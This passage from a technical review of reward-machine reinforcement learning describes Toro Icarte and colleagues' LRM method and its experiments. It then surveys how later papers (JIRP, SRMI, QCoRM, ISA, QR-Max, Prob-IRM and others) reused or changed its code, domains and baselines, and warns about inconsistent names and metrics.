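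For this task, Toro Icarte and colleagues chose a machine that remembers enough to predict what the agent will observe next. They considered and rejected two alternatives. The smallest machine that gives the right rewards has only one state, so it cannot remember anything. The machine whose best policy earns the most reward would be ideal, but finding it means solving the whole learning problem for every candidate.

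They call a machine *perfect* if the current observation, RM state and action predict the next observation and reward as well as the entire history does:

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ),

where xₜ is the RM state at time t. An optimal policy for a perfect machine is also optimal for the original problem. In the cookie domain, four states are enough: no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in green, and a cookie in blue.

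Predicting full observations would be expensive, particularly if they are images, so LRM predicts only which labels are possible. Let N(u, σ) be the set of labels that have ever come straight after label σ with the machine in state u. LRM looks for the machine, up to a maximum size, that minimises

Σ log |N(xₜ, σₜ)|

over all steps in the recorded experience. The fewer labels the machine leaves open, the lower its cost.

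Suppose the agent has pressed the button, found the blue room empty and returned to the hallway. With a one-state machine, six labels can follow "hallway": the hallway again, the orange room, and the green and blue rooms each with or without a cookie. The step adds ln 6, or about 1.79, to the score that the search minimizes. The four-state machine is already in its "cookie in green" state, which rules out an empty green room and a cookie in the blue one. Four labels remain, so the step adds ln 4, or about 1.39. Reductions like this lead the search to a machine that records where the cookie is.

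The 2019 version uses Tabu search. It starts from a random machine, evaluates every machine that differs from it by one transition, and moves to the one that scores best. It doesn't return to any of the last 100 machines it visited, which helps it avoid getting stuck on a machine that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. A search of 100 steps over a million recorded transitions took under two and a half minutes with 62 parallel workers.

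The agent first collects 200,000 steps of random experience, which LRM uses to find a machine with up to ten states. The agent then learns a policy with that machine. Whenever the agent observes a label outside the machine's predictions, LRM adds the episode so far to its data and searches again. If LRM finds a better-scoring machine, the agent switches to it and relearns its policy from scratch.

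The policy learner is either DDQN or a modified deep QRM. Ordinary QRM would also train RM states on steps that can't happen in them. The modified version skips a state if that state's prediction set excludes the label the agent has just seen. For example, when the agent finds a cookie in the green room, the modified version doesn't train the "no cookie" state.

### The LRM experiments

The other two domains use the same rooms and hallway, and in all three the agent's actions go wrong 5% of the time. In the *symbol domain*, the orange room displays one of three symbols and sometimes an arrow. The agent gets a reward of 1 for going to the matching symbol and -1 for going to a wrong one, and either choice ends the episode. If there is an arrow, the agent has to choose the matching symbol in the room it points to. In the *2-keys domain*, two locked doors stand between the agent and a coffee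 machine. Each door needs its own key, the agent can carry only one at a time, and the keys start in random rooms. The labels include how many keys are in view and whether the agent is carrying one.

These tasks are hard because the hallway looks the same on every visit, but the right direction depends on what the agent saw earlier.

Toro Icarte and colleagues compared LRM with four baselines. DDQN received the last ten observations. A3C, ACER and PPO, which improve a policy directly, each had an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information from one step to the next. All four also received the labelling function's output. The authors ran the three recurrent methods at least 30 times per domain with randomly chosen settings and plotted the best result at each point in training. For LRM they plotted the median of 30 runs, so the comparison favoured the baselines.

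LRM still did much better than the baselines, coming close to the optimal policy in the cookie and symbol domains. The baselines beat a random policy but made little progress in any domain. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues reported in *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, a preliminary version of the work, that five million steps didn't change this. When used with LRM, QRM learned faster than DDQN and found much better policies in the 2-keys domain, but it was less stable. With the same handmade reward machine for that domain, the trained QRM agent finished in 83 steps and the DDQN agent in 102. These figures come from one inspected run of each agent, so they only illustrate the difference.

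The main weakness of the experiments is their narrow range. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Toro Icarte and colleagues asked for standard benchmarks or practical tasks, and for a baseline that learns a model of the environment. The extended study still uses the same three domains and four baselines. The DDQN baseline also remembers only ten observations, enough for a direct trip between two rooms but not for a whole episode in the 2-keys domain.

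#### A better search in the extended study

In the later study, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared Tabu search with three alternatives on 120 search problems, with ten minutes for each. Simple local search that restarts from a new random machine whenever it gets stuck found or tied for the best solution on 85 problems. A constraint-programming solver did so on 60, an integer-programming solver on 38 and Tabu search on 28. The two solvers did well on small data sets but fell behind on large ones.

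With the new search, LRM reached an optimal policy in the cookie domain and performed considerably better overall than in 2019. Both papers link to the same Bitbucket repository, and LRM with Tabu search is a weaker baseline, so a later paper that compares against LRM should state which search it used.

On the largest data sets, raising the maximum number of states from five to ten cut the cost by about 9% in the symbol domain but barely changed it in the cookie domain, where four states are enough. The symbol domain has nine possible instructions, since each of the three symbols can appear with a left arrow, a right arrow or no arrow. A machine needs ten states to represent them all, including one for before the agent has read anything.

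#### The gravity domain

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked when predicting possible labels would be a poor substitute for predicting observations. The published paper contains such a case. An invisible force pulls the agent down, so trying to move up usually moves it down. A button switches the force off or on, and the agent earns a reward for eating a cookie above it. The best plan is to press the button and then go up.

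A perfect machine needs only two states, force on and force off, but LRM may never find it. Pressing the button changes how likely the agent is to reach the cookie, but the agent could already reach it, so the prediction sets are the same with one state or two. The second state therefore doesn't improve LRM's objective. Even if a user supplied the right machine, the modified QRM would go wrong, because it would train the "force off" state on steps the agent took while the force was on. The 2021 study still lists the problem as unsolved.

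## How later papers reused the code, the domains and the baselines

Some later researchers modified Toro Icarte's code, and some ported his environments to other software. Others wrote new code and kept only the tasks or the names of the baselines. An experiment with modified code is evidence about the original implementation, but one that runs new code on "office world" may use a different map, penalties and learning algorithm.

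### Modified versions of the original code

Xu and colleagues built two methods on the QRM package from Bitbucket. JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies) learns the reward machine while the agent learns to act. It starts with a guessed machine and trains with QRM until an episode brings a reward the machine did not predict. It then finds the smallest machine that fits every such episode and starts training again. The other method in the repository, AFRAI-RL, also infers the machine.

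The repository includes a version of LRM for comparison, labelled "qrm implementation". Xu and colleagues credit only the QRM package, so it is unclear whether the code that searches for a reward machine comes from Toro Icarte's LRM code. Their version needs Linux and TensorFlow 2, and it may be easier to start from than the original for someone who wants to run QRM on newer software.

JIRP works poorly when rewards are noisy. Suppose an agent finds platinum and sells it at a market where prices vary. The same events might earn 0.95 in one episode and 1 in the next, and no ordinary reward machine can output both. When the sequences of events differ slightly, JIRP adds states to account for reward differences that are due only to chance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025) let each transition output a probability distribution instead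 of a number. They based their prototype on the 2018 QRM code. A shorter version of the paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022.

Their algorithm, SRMI, assumes that the agent knows a bound ε on how far a reward can be from its mean. An episode contradicts the current machine if any reward differs from the machine's expected reward by more than ε. SRMI first tries to repair the machine by shifting its expected rewards, and searches for a new structure only if that fails. However, it can fail to distinguish reward distributions with different means. For example, with ε = 0.5, a single expected reward of 0.5 fits both rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose mean is 0.5, and rewards spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2, whose mean is 0.15. Corazza and colleagues exclude such cases from their convergence guarantee.

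They tested SRMI on two domains of their own, a mining task and a farming task, with ten runs per method. SRMI learned an optimal policy in both, while JIRP ran out of time. A simpler method, which replays each surprising episode many times and averages the rewards, was slower in the mining task and got stuck in the farming task, where the same episode rarely happens twice. All three methods did equally well when the noise was removed, which is good evidence that noise caused JIRP's failures.

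Levina and colleagues started from the newer GitHub code and combined it with Stable-Baselines3, a library of learning algorithms. They studied tasks whose parts can be done in any order. An RM for such a task needs a state for every possible set of finished parts, so a task with six parts needs 64 states. The agent can finish those six parts in 720 different orders.

Their method, QCoRM, learns one policy for each part instead of one for each RM state. It also estimates the number of steps left from each RM state. In a small example with two boxes to collect, the estimates are 12 steps if the agent starts with box 1 and 10 if it starts with box 2, so the agent starts with box 2. QCoRM reduces the reward for finishing a part when the whole episode takes longer than the best so far. This adjustment addresses the weakness of HRM, whose sub-policies ignore what comes after them. When Levina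 and colleagues removed it, the agent settled on worse policies in water world.

The experiments compared QCoRM with CRM, HRM, the cross-product baseline and DiRL, a method that learns from formal task specifications. Each method had ten runs of up to a million steps.

| Domain | Smaller task | Larger task |
|---|---|---|
| Box delivery (two or eight boxes) | HRM learned fastest; QCoRM found an optimal policy; DiRL's was worse | QCoRM learned fastest, then CRM; HRM and DiRL failed |
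| Office world (coffee to three or six offices) | QCoRM learned fastest; HRM's policy was not optimal | QCoRM learned fastest; DiRL failed |
| Water world (three or five colours) | QCoRM learned fastest, then CRM | QCoRM learned fastest, then CRM |
| HalfCheetah (three or four positions) | CRM learned faster than QCoRM at first | only QCoRM succeeded |

These tasks are hard for CRM by design because they need many RM states. With more than five boxes, ordinary RMs did not fit in memory. Levina and colleagues also gave CRM a smaller RM with the duplicate states merged, which makes the delivery comparison fairer.

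The paper gives a learning rate of 0.00001 for the tabular methods, where Toro Icarte and colleagues used 0.5. At 0.00001, a table entry that starts at 0 and has a constant target of 1 reaches only about 0.01 after a thousand updates. The agent can still rank its actions correctly, but its progress depends heavily on how many updates it makes per step. If the figure isn't a misprint, it puts the cross-product baseline at a particular disadvantage.

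### Ported environments and copied baselines

Daniel Furelos-Blanco's *Gym Subgoal Automata* package provides Gym versions of office world and water world. According to the README, the code is "heavily based" on Toro Icarte's. Furelos-Blanco and his co-authors used it for ISA (induction of subgoal automata), a method that learns a machine from episodes that succeed, fail or stop partway.

In the README's example, a user creates the coffee task with a randomly generated map and a seed, so the task name `OfficeWorldDeliverCoffee-v0` doesn't identify a map on its own. A reader also needs the `generation` setting and the seed to repeat an experiment.

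In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (2023), Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues moved on to craft world and let one reward machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. The machine for making a book calls the machines for paper and leather, in either order. An equivalent single machine can need exponentially more states. They found that a handwritten hierarchy led to faster learning than the equivalent single machine. They could also learn some hierarchies when they could not learn the equivalent single machine.

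Their 13 tasks include batter, compasses and cake, and none of them is among the ten that Toro Icarte and colleagues used. The new tasks suit the method because they build on one another. Because the tasks differ, craft world scores from this paper can't be compared with those from the JAIR article.

According to its README, *Hierarchies of Reward Machines* copied from three earlier systems the code that learns a machine: LRM, JIRP and DeepSynth, another method that infers automata. Some of the copied code was changed slightly. The paper compared only how well each system learned a machine, so its LRM results don't cover the agent that uses the machine.

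Even as a test of the search, the comparison is awkward for LRM, which looks for a machine that predicts which labels can come next. The method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues looks for one that distinguishes successful episodes from the rest, and a machine that predicts labels well can still do this poorly.

The same repository includes CRM with a handwritten machine. The README mentions copied code only for the three systems above, and CRM runs from the authors' own configuration scripts, so they probably rewrote it. They changed how the program draws random samples after finishing the experiments, and they warn that the current code may not reproduce the published numbers.

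### New code on the old domains

Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, used an extended office world to ask whether an agent should learn a model of its environment. CRM and QRM learn values without a model. R-Max, a standard alternative, builds one by counting what happens after each action. It treats each action as highly rewarding until it has enough data about that action, so the agent tries everything and can then plan.

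When R-Max runs on pairs of environment state and RM state, it has to relearn the office layout for every RM state. Trapasso and colleagues' QR-Max learns the layout once and the machine's transitions separately. On a 12 × 9 grid with four actions and eight RM states, if the agent needs 39 visits to each state-action pair before using the data, R-Max needs up to 108 × 8 × 4 × 39 = 134,784 visits. QR-Max needs 108 × 4 × 39 = 16,848 for the layout and 108 × 8 = 864 for the machine, since one observation of each machine transition is enough.

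QR-Max receives the current RM state but not the machine's rules. A variant, QR-MaxRM, receives the full machine and, like CRM, reuses each step for all RM states. The table gives the number of training steps each method took to match an optimal policy, averaged over ten runs.

| Map | QRM | R-Max | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 162,040 | 49,759 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| 12 × 9 office | 225,140 | 272,080 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
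| 15 × 15 maze | 9,910,340 | 82,000 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

QRM needed about 72 times as many steps as QR-MaxRM in the 12 × 9 office. Most of that gap probably comes from QR-MaxRM learning a model, which QRM doesn't do. In a wider set of tests by Trapasso and colleagues, QR-MaxRM was only about 1.5 to 2 times faster than R-Max, which also learns a model, when R-Max was given the full machine. Separating the layout from the machine helps much more when the agent doesn't know the machine.

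The maze has a nearby coffee machine worth a reward of 1 and a distant one worth 1,000, and QRM stayed with the nearby one for a long time. Initial values could matter a great deal here. R-Max and its variants start with values high enough for a reward of 1,000, but the initial value of 2 that Toro Icarte and colleagues used is optimistic only when the largest reward is about 1. Anyone who repeats the maze experiment should check QRM's initial values.

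Trapasso and colleagues also made actions unreliable and set a penalty of 100 for hitting a decoration, whereas hitting one earned nothing in the original. They published their own repository, where readers can check whether their QRM descends from the Bitbucket code.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) tried to remove the labelling function. Their machines read the environment state directly. A transition checks whether the agent's coordinates lie in a certain rectangle, rather than whether an event called "office E" has occurred. The user can write these conditions or let an algorithm called LSRM infer them from rewards. Rectangles suit coordinates but would be a poor way to recognise an office in a camera image.

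They wrote their own prototype and tested it on a 15 × 11 office grid, a continuous version of the grid and a modified car-driving task. When they gave the agent the reward machine, their method and QRM produced identical curves from the same random seeds. They had predicted this because the two methods make the same updates once the labels match the rectangles, so the result is a check on the software and shows no gain in learning speed. In the continuous office, LSRM learned the edges of one office to within about 0.002 of their true positions, and the agent performed well, though not optimally.

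*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) keeps the labelling function but allows it to make mistakes. The agent holds a probability for each RM state. If it is almost certain that it has no coffee and a sensor then gives a 65% chance of coffee, it assigns about 0.65 to "has coffee" and 0.35 to "no coffee yet". The method, Prob-IRM, learns the machine from these uncertain labels and passes the state probabilities to the policy network.

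Parac and colleagues built their code on RLlib, another reinforcement learning library, and trained agents with PPO. PPO isn't off-policy, so it can't directly use CRM's invented steps, which probably explains why neither CRM nor HRM is among the baselines. They compared their method with ISA, PPO plus a recurrent memory, and an agent that has a correct handwritten machine.

The Prob-IRM experiments used three office tasks on randomly generated maps and three water world tasks. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the coffee-and-mail task, where both the coffee and mail sensors were. At 90% sensor accuracy, Prob-IRM performed almost as well as the agent with the handwritten machine, though it took longer to learn. At 80%, it did worse on the four-location patrol, where one difficult seed lowered the average. The recurrent agent never solved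 the office tasks reliably. ISA solved them without noise but did much worse when noise was added.

ISA also failed on the hardest water world task without any noise, although its creators had reported better results. The failure may have little to do with the method, since Parac and colleagues rewrote the baseline and blame their own training software. It collects all the episodes that contradict the machine and passes them to ISA together, and the search then runs out of time.

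### Temporal-logic methods

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "eventually coffee, then the office". Software can turn a formula about finite episodes into a finite-state machine, so reward machine algorithms can learn from LTL specifications too.

Direct comparisons with temporal-logic methods are harder to make. Trapasso and colleagues left out an LTL method by Shao and Kwiatkowska, arguing that on finite episodes it reduces to Q-learning and QRM, both of which they ran. The argument is reasonable, but running the method would have been stronger evidence.

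Levina and colleagues ran DiRL from its creators' repository, after translating their reward machines into the graphs that DiRL needs. DiRL doesn't let the user set the number of environment steps in advance, and it gives a full evaluation only at the end of training. The plots therefore show separate points for DiRL and curves for the other methods. DiRL's failures on the larger tasks could come partly from the translation.

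### Checking a comparison

None of the scores above can be compared directly with those in the JAIR article, because each study changed the domain, the map, the tasks or the metric. Krug and Neider, for example, average the total reward of 20 test runs, each limited to 500 steps, and divide by the maximum possible. An agent that finishes in 400 steps scores 1, the same as one that finishes in 40. Under the average reward per step that Toro Icarte and colleagues used, the slower agent would score a tenth as much as the faster one.

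The underlying learning algorithm should also be the same. Levina and colleagues used TD3 instead of DDPG for HalfCheetah and gave every network three layers of 512 units. CRM's layers in the original water world were twice as wide, so the narrower layers might hold CRM back on tasks with many RM states.

What each agent knew at the start also matters when comparing results, because an agent given a handwritten reward machine has less to learn than one that must infer it. Corazza and colleagues compared SRMI with a deep hierarchical agent based on the 2018 code. They gave the hierarchical agent the structure of the machine, while SRMI had to learn it. SRMI still performed better, which makes the result more convincing.

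The names need the same care:

| Name | Toro Icarte and colleagues | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| QRM | Q-learning that updates every RM state after each step | the cross-product baseline in Levina and colleagues |
| HRM | hierarchical learning with one option per RM transition | a hierarchy of reward machines in Furelos-Blanco and colleagues |
| SRM | not used | stochastic reward machine in Corazza and colleagues; symbolic reward machine in Krug and Neider |

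The first row causes the most confusion. In the plots by Levina and colleagues, CRM learns the office tasks much faster than "QRM". A reader who took that for the 2018 method would conclude that CRM is far better in tabular tasks, where the two make identical updates. Trapasso and colleagues appear to mean the original method by QRM, because they list ordinary Q-learning separately and say that QRM uses knowledge of the reward machine, but their description of it also sounds like the cross-product baseline.

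The meaning of "reward shaping" also varies. Parac and colleagues set the potential of an RM state to the number of states minus the distance to success, so shaping adds a large penalty when the agent breaks a decoration. The version by Toro Icarte and colleagues adds a bonus instead. Parac and colleagues keep shaping on by default because it helped in their tests, whereas Toro Icarte and colleagues found that it hurt performance in multitask water world. These findings don't contradict each other, because the potentials are so different.
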